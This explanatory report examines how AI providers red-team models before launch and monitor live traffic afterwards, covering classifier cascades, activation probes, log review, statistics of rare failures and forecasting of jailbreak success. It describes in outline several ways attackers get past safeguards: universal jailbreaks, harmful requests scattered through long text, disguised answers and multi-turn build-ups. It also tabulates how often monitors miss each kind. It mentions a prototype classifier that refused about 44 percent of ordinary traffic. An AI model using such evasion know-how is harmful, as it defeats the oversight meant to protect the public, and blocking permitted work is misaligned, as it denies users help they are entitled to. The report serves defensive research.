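# Can monitoring of live AI traffic catch misuse that red-teaming before launch missed?

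## What is tested before launch and what is watched afterwards

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let the public use large language models, programs that answer written requests and increasingly carry out tasks on a computer. Some users want help with fraud, computer break-ins or, in the most serious cases, biological weapons. To prevent this, providers red-team a model before launch and monitor its use afterwards. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make the model produce harmful output, and the provider fixes what it can. Monitors are automated systems that score requests, answers and accounts for signs of misuse.

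A completion is the text or action that a model produces in answer to a request. An exchange is a request and its completion. Production traffic is all the exchanges between a launched model and its real users.

### The path of one request

Suppose a user asks GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI launched in September 2026, why an experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing. The question is dual-use, because a vaccine researcher might ask it, but so might someone planning to cause harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, lists this kind of troubleshooting among the things OpenAI restricts and describes most of what happens after a user asks.

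The first obstacle to misuse is the model itself. OpenAI trained Astra to decline requests that its policies forbid. It also trained in a stricter setting, in which the model refuses a wider range of dual-use questions, and which OpenAI can switch on for accounts that look risky. But a jailbreak, a way of wording or structuring requests that gets a model to answer what it should refuse, can defeat this training. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which describes safeguards for Google's model, gives that weakness as the reason for adding monitors.

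Next, a fast classifier checks only whether the messages concern biology and chemistry or cybersecurity, the two areas that this part of OpenAI's system covers. It passes the virus question, but not a request for a sonnet, to a slower and more thorough model. Engineers call this arrangement a cascade. Anthropic also has a milder option than blocking. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), published by the company, explains that when a classifier flags a possible request for spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the hidden text that steers the model, so that it answers more cautiously.

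OpenAI's slower model then sorts the completion into a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it belongs to a high-risk part. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds a probe, a small classifier that takes little compute and reads the internal activations of the model writing the answer (the numbers it computes to produce each word) instead of its text. When the probe finds signs that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. In its developer guide, OpenAI suggests showing a loading spinner during such delays.

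An ordinary user who asks the virus question will probably be refused or blocked. A laboratory that OpenAI has vetted through its trusted-access programme may get an answer, but its use is still monitored and the most dangerous categories of request are still blocked.

Either way, the exchange normally goes into a log, which software and then people review later. The main exception is zero data retention, under which the provider does not store a customer's exchanges. Anthropic summarises individual exchanges and analyses each account's summaries together, because some campaigns look harmless one message at a time. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained reviewers read a flagged conversation in context, along with any relevant pattern in the user's earlier behaviour, and then dismiss it, escalate it or find a violation. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models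 through its Azure cloud service, also has authorised employees assess flagged content, except for customers it has approved for modified monitoring.

As a last step, OpenAI can watch an account more closely, apply stricter blocking to it, cut off its access to advanced biology or cybersecurity help, or suspend or ban it. OpenAI may also ban the same person's other accounts, and users can appeal. It notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others.

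Thousands of people may reach the model through one company's app, so OpenAI recommends that such companies attach a safety identifier, a code that stands for one end user, to each request. OpenAI can then block that user without blocking the company. If a company's traffic repeatedly reaches high risk levels, OpenAI warns the company, and it ends the company's access to the model if the high-risk requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days.

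### Blocking and log review

Monitoring after launch takes two forms. A blocking classifier can stop or reroute an exchange while it is happening, and log review searches stored exchanges afterwards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report on the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, explains that offline monitors perform better because they avoid the limits on computing cost and delay that real-time classifiers face, but that they do not let the company step in right away.

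How much late detection matters depends on the harm. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give the example of stolen data, which nobody can get back once it is out. Late detection may matter less for biological weapons. OpenAI expects that a novice would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, and the experts Anthropic consulted also stressed long timescales and repeated interactions. If they are right, a reviewer who finds the early exchanges in a log may still have time to close the account before the later ones.

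Log review can also cover a wider range of misuse than blocking. Every false alarm from a blocking classifier interrupts a customer, which gives providers a reason to block only a few clearly defined harms. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned users before launch that the extra checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security. Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Opus 4 at first covered only biological weapons. In its log review, Anthropic groups conversations by topic, looks for unusual spikes in account activity, and compares its own records with outside reports and discussions on hacker forums. It also uses offline monitoring to estimate how often the blocking classifiers missed harmful exchanges and how often they stopped harmless ones.

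### Red-teaming

Unlike monitoring, red-teaming starts with chosen testers and a list of feared harms. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) describes how the company invites independent experts to contribute to its risk assessments. For example, scientists examined how well its o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments. Anthropic works with specialists in terrorism, radicalisation, child safety and mental health.

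For Astra, OpenAI hired four private red-teaming firms and ran its own automated attack programs. The testers replayed old jailbreaks, varied them systematically and searched for new ones. They had information that no ordinary user has. The outside firms could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt, and much of the internal work used the model's private reasoning and the safeguard policies. The catastrophic scenarios OpenAI listed for cybersecurity were a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure, and a major intrusion into international finance.

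A red team is a few well-informed people who work from a list. Members of the public are far more numerous and, though less well informed, aren't limited to a list.

Testing and monitoring overlap somewhat in practice. Red-teaming continues after launch, partly through bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting jailbreaks. Test results also influence how monitoring is designed. When Anthropic evaluated a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, it concluded that the tool could increase spam. Before releasing the tool, the company built new detection methods and a way to disable it for suspicious accounts.

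### Measuring a monitor

Four measures describe how well a monitor works. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 exchanges are harmful, and the monitor flags 28 exchanges. Real misuse is probably less common than this.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 20 | 970 | 990 |
| Total | 28 | 972 | 1,000 |

- **Base rate** is the share of all exchanges that are truly harmful: 10 of 1,000, or 1 percent.
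- **Recall** is the share of harmful exchanges that the monitor flags: 8 of 10, or 80 percent. Some researchers, Kramár and colleagues among them, report the remainder instead, here 20 percent, and call it the false-negative rate.
- **False-positive rate** is the share of harmless exchanges that the monitor flags: 20 of 990, or about 2 percent.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged exchanges that are truly harmful: 8 of 28, or about 29 percent.

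This monitor rarely flags an innocent exchange, but most of its alarms are false because innocent exchanges far outnumber misuse. Precision drops further as misuse gets rarer. Recall and the false-positive rate do not depend on the base rate in this way, which matters because misuse makes up a far larger share of a benchmark than of real traffic. Pramod and colleagues therefore cap the false-positive rate, to represent the number of false alarms a provider can handle, and measure a monitor's recall under that cap.

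One scoring scheme gives a flag full credit only if it arrives after the model's first harmful commitment and before the model carries out the attacker's goal. Under ordinary recall, a flag counts just as much if it arrives once the damage is done.

Researchers who build a benchmark can fill in every cell of such a table because they know which exchanges they made harmful. When a provider monitors production traffic, its reviewers can sort the 28 flagged exchanges into 8 harmful and 20 harmless, which is enough to calculate precision. They cannot calculate recall, because they do not know about the two harmful exchanges that the monitor left unflagged along with 970 harmless ones. Any figure for recall has to come from a test set, or from a further search of the logs that finds some of what the monitor missed.

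### Four ways in which red-teaming can miss misuse

A red team can test for the right harm and still miss a new jailbreak that produces it. OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without redesign, exist for any deep-learning model. A blocking classifier gives some protection, since a harmful completion can look harmful even when the request was strange. But OpenAI tested Astra together with its safeguards, so an attack that succeeds against the whole system has got past the blocking classifiers as well as the model. Only log review or an outside report can then reveal it. Anthropic plans to reinforce its classifiers within days to weeks of discovering such a jailbreak.

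Red-teaming can miss kinds of misuse that nobody thought to list. When OpenAI opened GPT-3, an early model, to developers in 2020, it worried most about political influence operations. It capped the length of outputs because earlier campaigns had relied on long misleading articles. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that people also used the model for spam promoting dubious medical products and for role-playing racist fantasies, which had featured less prominently in its first risk assessments. Blocking classifiers are weak against unlisted misuse because providers train them on much the same list that guides the red team. Log review could in principle catch it, if reviewers look for odd patterns without deciding beforehand what those should be. As Pramod and colleagues point out, any written list of harms will be incomplete, and that limits monitoring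 as much as testing.

Some failures are too rare to appear in testing before launch. If a model fails once in a million exchanges, 10,000 test prompts drawn from similar traffic have about a 1 percent chance of showing the failure even once. A service that handles 100 million exchanges would produce about 100 such failures. Live monitoring has a clear advantage here because it runs on the traffic in which the failures occur. It still has to recognise them, though, and a harm this rare is easily lost among false alarms.

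**The users, the tools or the model can change after launch.** OpenAI published the Astra system card on 3 September 2026. It added two further models on 22 September and "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, on 29 September. OpenAI documented those changes, but it has no comparable occasion to test again when an outside company connects the model to a new tool or when a different sort of customer arrives. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* therefore recommends that developers red-team their own applications. Monitoring covers the traffic as it changes, so it could in principle catch new misuse that these changes bring, either by blocking it or through the logs. The monitors also need updating, because activation patterns differ between models and OpenAI has to train new probes for each one.

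Live monitoring could therefore catch some misuse of every kind, with log review as the main way to catch unlisted harms and attacks that beat the whole system. Whether it does so in practice depends on two questions. One is whether ordinary traffic hides misuse. A monitor has to pick out a few harmful exchanges from a vast number of harmless ones, at a false-positive rate that customers and reviewers can tolerate. Some harmless exchanges also look very similar to harmful ones. For example, Kramár and colleagues note that harmful cybersecurity requests closely resemble common and valuable defensive work.

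The other question is whether monitoring covers more than the red team did. To tell whether red-teaming missed a problem found in live traffic, one has to know what the red team tried. A count of banned accounts is not enough, because a provider may have known about a weakness before launch and deliberately left it for monitoring to catch.

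## How much a red team can cover before launch

A popular model gets far more real use than any test can match. In mid-2025 people sent OpenAI's ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary of research that OpenAI took part in. The number has probably grown since. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its products had more than a billion active users, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). OpenAI also found that people send 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) puts the company's own traffic at over 3.2 quadrillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a month, about seven times as much as a year earlier.

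### Tests against traffic

The first red teams for these models were small. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reports that the company engaged more than 50 experts, and the *GPT-4o System Card* reports more than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them.

In an early Anthropic study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to try to make a model behave badly in conversation. They collected 38,961 attacks, most of them one to four turns long. Even at four messages each, that is about 156,000 messages. ChatGPT received that many in under six seconds in mid-2025. The attacks were also less varied than one might expect from 324 people, because about 50 of them produced around 80 percent of the attacks.

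Automation has since made attempts much cheaper. OpenAI trained GPT-Red, an attacking model that sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again. The training used as much computing power as some of the company's largest post-training runs (the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant). For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated red-teaming took the equivalent of 200,000 hours, or about 23 years, on a single Nvidia A100 chip. That estimate excludes the computing that the attacking models used.

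Processor time can't be converted exactly into a number of attempts, but if each chip handled 1,000 tokens a second, which is a rough guess, the tests covered 720 billion tokens. OpenAI (2025) reported that its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models, handled 6 billion tokens a minute. At that rate, customers use 720 billion tokens in two hours, or ten times as many in 20 hours if the guess is ten times too low. Automated red-teaming may therefore have increased coverage from the equivalent of seconds of traffic to hours. That is a big improvement, but a model stays in use for months.

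### The arithmetic of rare failures

Does the gap in size matter? It depends on how rare the failures are. Write *p* for the share of exchanges in which the model gives harmful help, and *m* for the number of tests. If every test is an independent random draw from the same traffic that the model will face after launch, the chance that all *m* tests come back clean is

(1 − *p*)^*m*

In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million failure and 10,000 tests, the chance that the tests miss the failure is 99 percent. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume, the same failure would occur about 2,500 times a day.

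The formula also shows which failure rates a clean result rules out. If a failure rate of *p* gives a 5 percent chance of a clean run, any higher rate would have shown up at least 95 percent of the time. Taking natural logarithms of (1 − *p*)^*m* = 0.05 gives *m* × log(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, log(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*m*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Clean tests | Chance of missing a one-in-a-million failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out (95% bound) | Failures at that rate in a billion exchanges |
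|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 1 in 333 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 99% | 1 in 3,333 | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 90% | 1 in 33,333 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 37% | 1 in 333,333 | 3,000 |
| 3 million | 5% | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |

A provider would need to run 3 billion tests without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is no more than one per billion exchanges. That is more than the number of messages ChatGPT handled in a day in mid-2025.

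All of this assumes that test queries resemble real ones, but a red team's queries don't. This can make a failure easier or harder to find. Suppose a model fails only under one kind of attack, which makes up 1 in 10,000 exchanges and succeeds 1 time in 100. Its overall failure rate is again one in a million. A red team that tries this attack needs only about 300 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it succeed, whereas random sampling from traffic would take 3 million. But a team that never thinks of the attack won't find the failure, no matter how many tests it runs.

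### Forecasting failures from near misses

Counting only passes and failures ignores that some queries come much closer than others to breaking a model. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these near misses in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures that a small test would not show.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer to a given query *x* its elicitation probability, *p*(*x*). Providers can estimate it by running a query many times or, for one exact sentence, by reading off the probability that the model assigns to it. For a launch with *n* queries, *x*₁ to *xₙ*, three quantities follow:

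- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among them: max *p*(*xᵢ*). It stands for the most effective jailbreak that anyone will try.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as one half.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance that at least one query gets a harmful answer if each runs once: 1 − (1 − *p*(*x*₁)) × (1 − *p*(*x*₂)) × … × (1 − *p*(*xₙ*)).

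The aggregate risk across many queries can be high even when the riskiest query is very unlikely to succeed. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 63 percent. Jones and colleagues found the same pattern in their data. An attacker who relies on luck in this way will usually get many refusals first, and people reviewing the logs might notice them.

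To forecast these quantities, one has to know how the highest elicitation probabilities grow as the number of queries rises. The researchers first convert each elicitation probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises whenever *p* rises. Let *S*(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, predicts that the maxima of many different distributions approach one of three shapes. One of the three is the Gumbel distribution, and if the highest scores follow it, they lie close to a straight line:

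log *S*(ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*

The Gumbel-tail method fits *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test set by ordinary least squares. For a launch with *n* queries, the relevant score ψ is the one that only one query in *n* exceeds, so setting *S* to 1/*n* gives −log *n* = *a*ψ + *b*. The method then solves for ψ and converts it back to a probability with *p* = exp(−exp(−ψ)). The researchers argue by analogy, without proof, that the scores follow a Gumbel distribution. They compare this to the regular way models improve with more training, and then check how well the forecasts do.

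To illustrate the straight line with invented numbers, suppose the best of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of one in 1,000,000, and the best of 1,000 has one in 10,000. The number of zeros has fallen by a third, from six to four, and on a straight line it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast for the best of 10,000 queries is then about 2.7 zeros, or one in 460, and for the best of 100,000 it is about one in 60. A tester who ran each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen only refusals.

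Jones and colleagues tested the method on ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had tuned only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries designed to draw out harmful information. The models under test were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. In most experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, because this takes far less computation than sampling many full answers. They split the queries into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and larger sets of 10,000 to 90,000 that simulated a launch, then compared each forecast with what the larger set contained.

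The baseline was a simpler log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so extrapolates from typical queries instead of the most extreme ones. The errors below are averages in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Error for worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Error for behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
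| Error for aggregate risk (from 1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of worst-query forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The last row matters most for safety, because a forecast that is too low may lead a developer to launch a model that needs more work. The Gumbel-tail method tends to overestimate risk, while the log-normal method usually underestimates it. The Gumbel-tail method also improves more with extra testing. Going from 100 to 1,000 test queries cut its error for worst-query risk by 0.68 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.08 for the log-normal method.

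Still, an error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72 percent of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The probabilities were mostly tiny, so a large relative error could be a small absolute one. But that offers little reassurance to a provider that wants to know whether one query in a billion will work.

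A smaller experiment came closer to what a provider would want to know. The researchers sampled 100 to 500 full answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each contained a key piece of harmful information. The average error for worst-query risk was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. In some cases, a query in the simulated launch succeeded more than half the time although no test query had. The method predicted 75 percent of these cases. This is the paper's most encouraging result, although it covers one model and at most 10,000 queries per launch.

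Red teams could also use such forecasts to decide how to divide their computing budget. In a choice between a model that uses little compute and writes many attacks and one that uses more compute and writes fewer, better attacks, the forecasts were right 63 percent of the time. That was a modest gain over always choosing the model that won more often, which would have been right 54 percent of the time. The forecasts' accuracy rose to 79 percent when the choice made a difference of more than two orders of magnitude.

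It is uncertain how far these results carry over to a real launch, because Jones and colleagues tested them at a much smaller scale. Their simulated launches for worst-query risk were at most 900 times as large as the test sets. For aggregate risk, they simulated up to 500,000 queries by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000. Going from 1,000 test queries to one day of ChatGPT traffic means extrapolating by a factor of more than a million. They expect the line to continue that far, but checking it would mean generating millions to billions of queries, which they considered too expensive. Anthropic has also replaced the models they studied, so the errors may be larger or smaller on current ones.

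The more serious problem is that the researchers draw test and launch queries from the same source. This assumes that attackers do not adapt, but real attackers can change their approach once they see what the model refuses. People also find new uses for a model as it improves. The researchers suggest using past traffic as the test set, or running the forecasts continuously after launch and using the highest elicitation probability so far to gauge how close the model is to failing. The second option would make the method a form of live monitoring and reduce the mismatch between test and launch queries, but the provider would have to rerun real users' queries many times.

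### Depth against breadth

Red-team prompts are a poor sample of real traffic, partly because they are meant to be harder: a red team can try more determined attacks on the harms it targets than ordinary traffic is likely to contain. In one test of Astra, OpenAI used automated attackers that read the model's replies and changed strategy over several turns. The model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of the allotted attempts. When OpenAI judged outside firms' jailbreaks, it looked at how much forbidden behaviour each one unlocked and whether the model still worked well enough to be useful to an attacker.

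OpenAI's internal searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws), and OpenAI added protections against these jailbreaks. The four outside firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. A provider that relied on live traffic to reveal such weaknesses might wait a long time for someone to try them, and the first person to succeed could be a real attacker.

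Hard tests do not measure how often real users will get harmful help, however. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that Astra is harder to jailbreak in the ways the set covers, but OpenAI cautions that performance on deliberately adversarial prompts does not represent production traffic.

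A red team can't easily widen the range of harms it finds through effort alone. Ganguli and colleagues gave their workers a short list of example topics but let them choose their own. The workers found harms ranging from offensive language to subtler unethical advice, but the study did not uncover or consider copyright and trademark problems, which specialists had identified when they tested an image generator. More attempts by the same 50 prolific workers might not have uncovered those problems.

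Public chat logs give a rough idea of how much variety a red team misses. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) examined 16,854 queries from two public collections of chatbot conversations, written by users whom nobody had instructed to break the model. The researchers had GPT-4 label the jailbreak tactics in each query, then grouped similar ones, which left 5,688 distinct tactics. The same procedure found only 66 in 500 queries from HH-RLHF, the Anthropic collection through which Ganguli and colleagues released their attacks.

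The raw counts make the difference look larger than it is. The sample of logs was 34 times as large, and the researchers had filtered it to keep queries that a moderation tool flagged and that got a harmful answer from a lightly protected model. Per 100 queries, the logs contained 34 distinct tactics and HH-RLHF contained 13. Tactics repeat more often as a sample grows, so if the two were equally varied, the logs should have had fewer distinct tactics per 100 queries. The logs were therefore probably more varied than the crowdworkers' attacks, though some of the gap must come from the filtering.

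Automated attacks are a closer match for the variety in the logs. PAIR, which uses a language model to propose and revise attacks, produced 162 distinct tactics in 400 queries, or 41 per 100. That rate is higher than the rate in the logs, but the small sample favours PAIR, and only equal samples could settle which is more varied. These counts also cover ways of attacking a model, not the harms people want help with, so they cannot reveal misuse that nobody predicted.

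Red teams can narrow the gap by using examples from real traffic. *WildTeaming* recombined the tactics it found in the logs and produced up to 4.6 times as many distinct successful attacks as other automated methods. OpenAI tests new models on difficult conversations from production traffic, chosen from cases that its existing models handled badly. But such tests can only include what someone has already noticed in earlier traffic, so their coverage depends partly on how well the provider monitored its previous models.

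## Blocking harmful completions as they are generated

Unlike a red team, a blocking classifier scores every exchange. To be useful, it has to detect harm while the model is still generating its response, with a cost and false-positive rate that the provider can accept across all its traffic.

### From written rules to a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds a classifier for this purpose. Anthropic starts with a constitution, a plain-language list of rules for what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the allowed categories include high-school chemistry and lists of common medicines. Without the allowed categories, the classifier would block far too much harmless content.

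A language model with no safety training then writes requests that span these categories, along with harmful and harmless answers to each. Another model filters out accidental refusals. The researchers multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. They also use a model to generate further attacks, so automated red-teaming supplies part of the training data. The training data also includes harmless queries, which the researchers collected from contractors, not from users.

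Finally, they fine-tune a language model (train it further) on these examples until it can tell harmful text from harmless text. To cover a new harm, Anthropic can edit the rules and repeat the process without waiting for real cases of misuse.

The finished classifier gives a score, and the provider chooses a threshold above which the system blocks the completion. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more innocent users. Sharma and colleagues tried many thresholds and kept those that caught the most jailbreaks while holding false positives under fixed limits. One limit was that the classifiers could raise the false-positive rate by no more than half a percentage point on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs.

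### Stopping an answer midway

Chatbots display an answer while they are still writing it, so a classifier that checked only finished answers would either delay every answer or act too late. The 2025 system uses an input classifier, which reads the request before the model replies, and an output classifier, which rescores the answer after each token. The system stops the answer as soon as the output classifier's score passes the threshold.

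Training the output classifier is awkward because each example has one label for the whole answer, while the classifier has to judge from the opening words. Let *y* be 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, and let *pₜ* be the classifier's estimate, after *t* tokens, that the complete answer will be harmful. For an answer of *n* tokens, the main part of the training penalty is

BCE(*y*, *p*₁) + BCE(*y*, *p*₂) + … + BCE(*y*, *pₙ*)

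Binary cross-entropy (BCE) equals −log *p* for a harmful answer and −log(1 − *p*) for a harmless one, where *p* is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the answer is harmful. It is small when the estimate is close to the label and very large when the classifier is confidently wrong. Because BCE is summed over all positions, a classifier that recognises harm early has a lower total loss.

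Once a live system stops an answer, the decision can't be undone. During training, the researchers therefore gradually replace the estimate at each token with the highest estimate up to that point in the answer. If a harmless answer scores 0.9 after five tokens and 0.1 after twenty, a live system might already have cut it off at the fifth token, so the penalty at the twentieth should reflect the 0.9.

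Simple software errors can defeat this kind of blocking. In one case, a bug let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer, which made it look as though a red-teamer had found a universal jailbreak.

### The first red-team results

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype safeguard meant to stop Claude 3.5 Sonnet from answering requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours. They could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. When Sharma and colleagues counted only answers with detail similar to the unguarded model's, the most successful participant had answers to six questions across all their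 reports.

Sharma and colleagues argue that a success rate of six out of ten would still leave a novice in difficulty, because making a weapon takes many steps. They offer a simple model, only as an illustration, in which an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent and equally hard, the chance of getting detailed answers for all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent.

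The larger problem was that the prototype refused about 44 percent of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for a commercial product. The researchers then built a more selective version for chemical weapons alone. On 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and it added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to under 5 percent, but no human red team attacked it. The paper's abstract gives both the thousands of hours of human testing and the low refusal rate, so readers can easily miss that they describe different systems.

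Anthropic, in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, also acknowledges that a bug bounty against the first generation turned up one universal jailbreak.

### Reading both sides of the exchange

Further testing exposed a weakness in using separate classifiers. Some attackers scattered a harmful request across a longer text, and others got the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the request. These attacks often made the model less capable. In one test, Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions fell from 74 percent to 49 percent under one attack and 32 percent under another. The gap between the two worried the researchers, since it suggests that someone could find an attack that weakens the model less.

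In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the request and answer together as the model writes. The rate at which red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities fell by more than half, but the amount of computation rose by 50 percent because a larger model now had to read every answer.

To reduce compute, they built a cascade in which a classifier about a third the size of the large one screens all traffic and passes on roughly 10 percent of it. Many false alarms are acceptable at the screening stage because a flag only sends the exchange to the large classifier. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses an average of about 0.33 for screening plus 0.10 for the second check, or 0.43 in all.

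A probe can do the screening with almost no extra computation. It multiplies each of the model's internal activations by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for a mid-sized open model from Google, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against 8 billion for a small separate classifier. When a probe does the screening and passes on 5.5 percent of traffic, the computation required, in the same units, falls from 0.43 to about 0.055, which matches the eightfold reduction they report.

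Two changes to the training made the probe accurate enough to use. The first averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't trigger a flag. The second gives little weight in the training penalty to the parts of an answer that the probe scores as harmless. Otherwise, training would push the probe's score towards 50 percent from the first word, because the same innocent opening can lead to a harmful answer or a harmless one.

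When the probe passes an exchange on to the classifier, the system combines their scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier. The combination works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

| System | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | Refusals on production traffic | Red-team attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts |
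|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers, rebuilt | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 28 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Cascade of probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

A serious vulnerability here is an attack that gets at least half the detail an unguarded model would give on more than five of eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that red-teamers spent 1,736 hours on the final system. They averaged about two attempts a minute, so many of the red-teamers probably used scripts. The researchers don't give total hours for the other three systems, only how long successful attacks took to find. The four universal jailbreaks against the separate classifiers took an average of 27 hours each to find, and the only one against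 the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The only serious vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours and was not universal.

The fall in cost is the clearest result. Anthropic says the final system adds about 1 percent to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7 percent for the 2025 version.

The gain in robustness is less certain, because the last row of the table is based on a single vulnerability. If the final system were no better than the separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. The contests also changed. For the two cascades, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions, which should have made the attacks stronger. But it also paid less for attacks that answered only some of the questions, so people may have reported fewer of them.

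Refusals fell by about a third between the older classifiers and the final system, when both cover the same range of weapons. Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for that range, and it refused 0.073 percent, compared with 0.05 percent for the final system. Anthropic describes an 87 percent drop, from 0.38 percent to 0.05 percent, but those two figures measure different things. The 0.38 percent is the increase in refusals that the chemical-weapons classifiers caused in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The 0.05 percent is the share of all queries that the final system flagged during December 2025, when it ran on live traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking anything. That share includes any real misuse, and it covers biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two intermediate designs, presumably as a trade-off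 for using little compute or being more robust.

### Google's probes for Gemini

The Gemini probes that Kramár and colleagues describe are narrower. They screen only the user's side of the conversation for requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from one layer in the middle of the model. Anthropic's probe uses activations from every layer and keeps running through the answer. A probe that screens only requests can't detect a harmful answer to an innocent-looking request.

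Long inputs were the main difficulty. A programmer may paste in several whole codebases, and Google's long test inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. When a probe averages its score over that much text, one harmful sentence barely changes the average. Using the highest score of any token instead causes false alarms, because some harmless token in that much text will usually score high by chance. One probe that used the highest score flagged 82 percent of ordinary long inputs.

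The probe that the researchers chose for further experiments averages the scores in each run of ten consecutive tokens, giving more weight to the tokens it has learned to treat as important, and then uses the highest average. It learned only from short inputs. Training a probe directly on long inputs also worked but cost 22 times as much, partly because the activations did not fit in the chips' memory.

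The table compares it with a simple averaging probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's cheaper language models, prompted to classify each request.

| | Averaging probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed: short attack requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed: attacks in long inputs | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed: attacks that build up over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
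| Missed: known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed: newly written jailbreaks | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| False alarms: short, ordinary requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms: short, legitimate security requests | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

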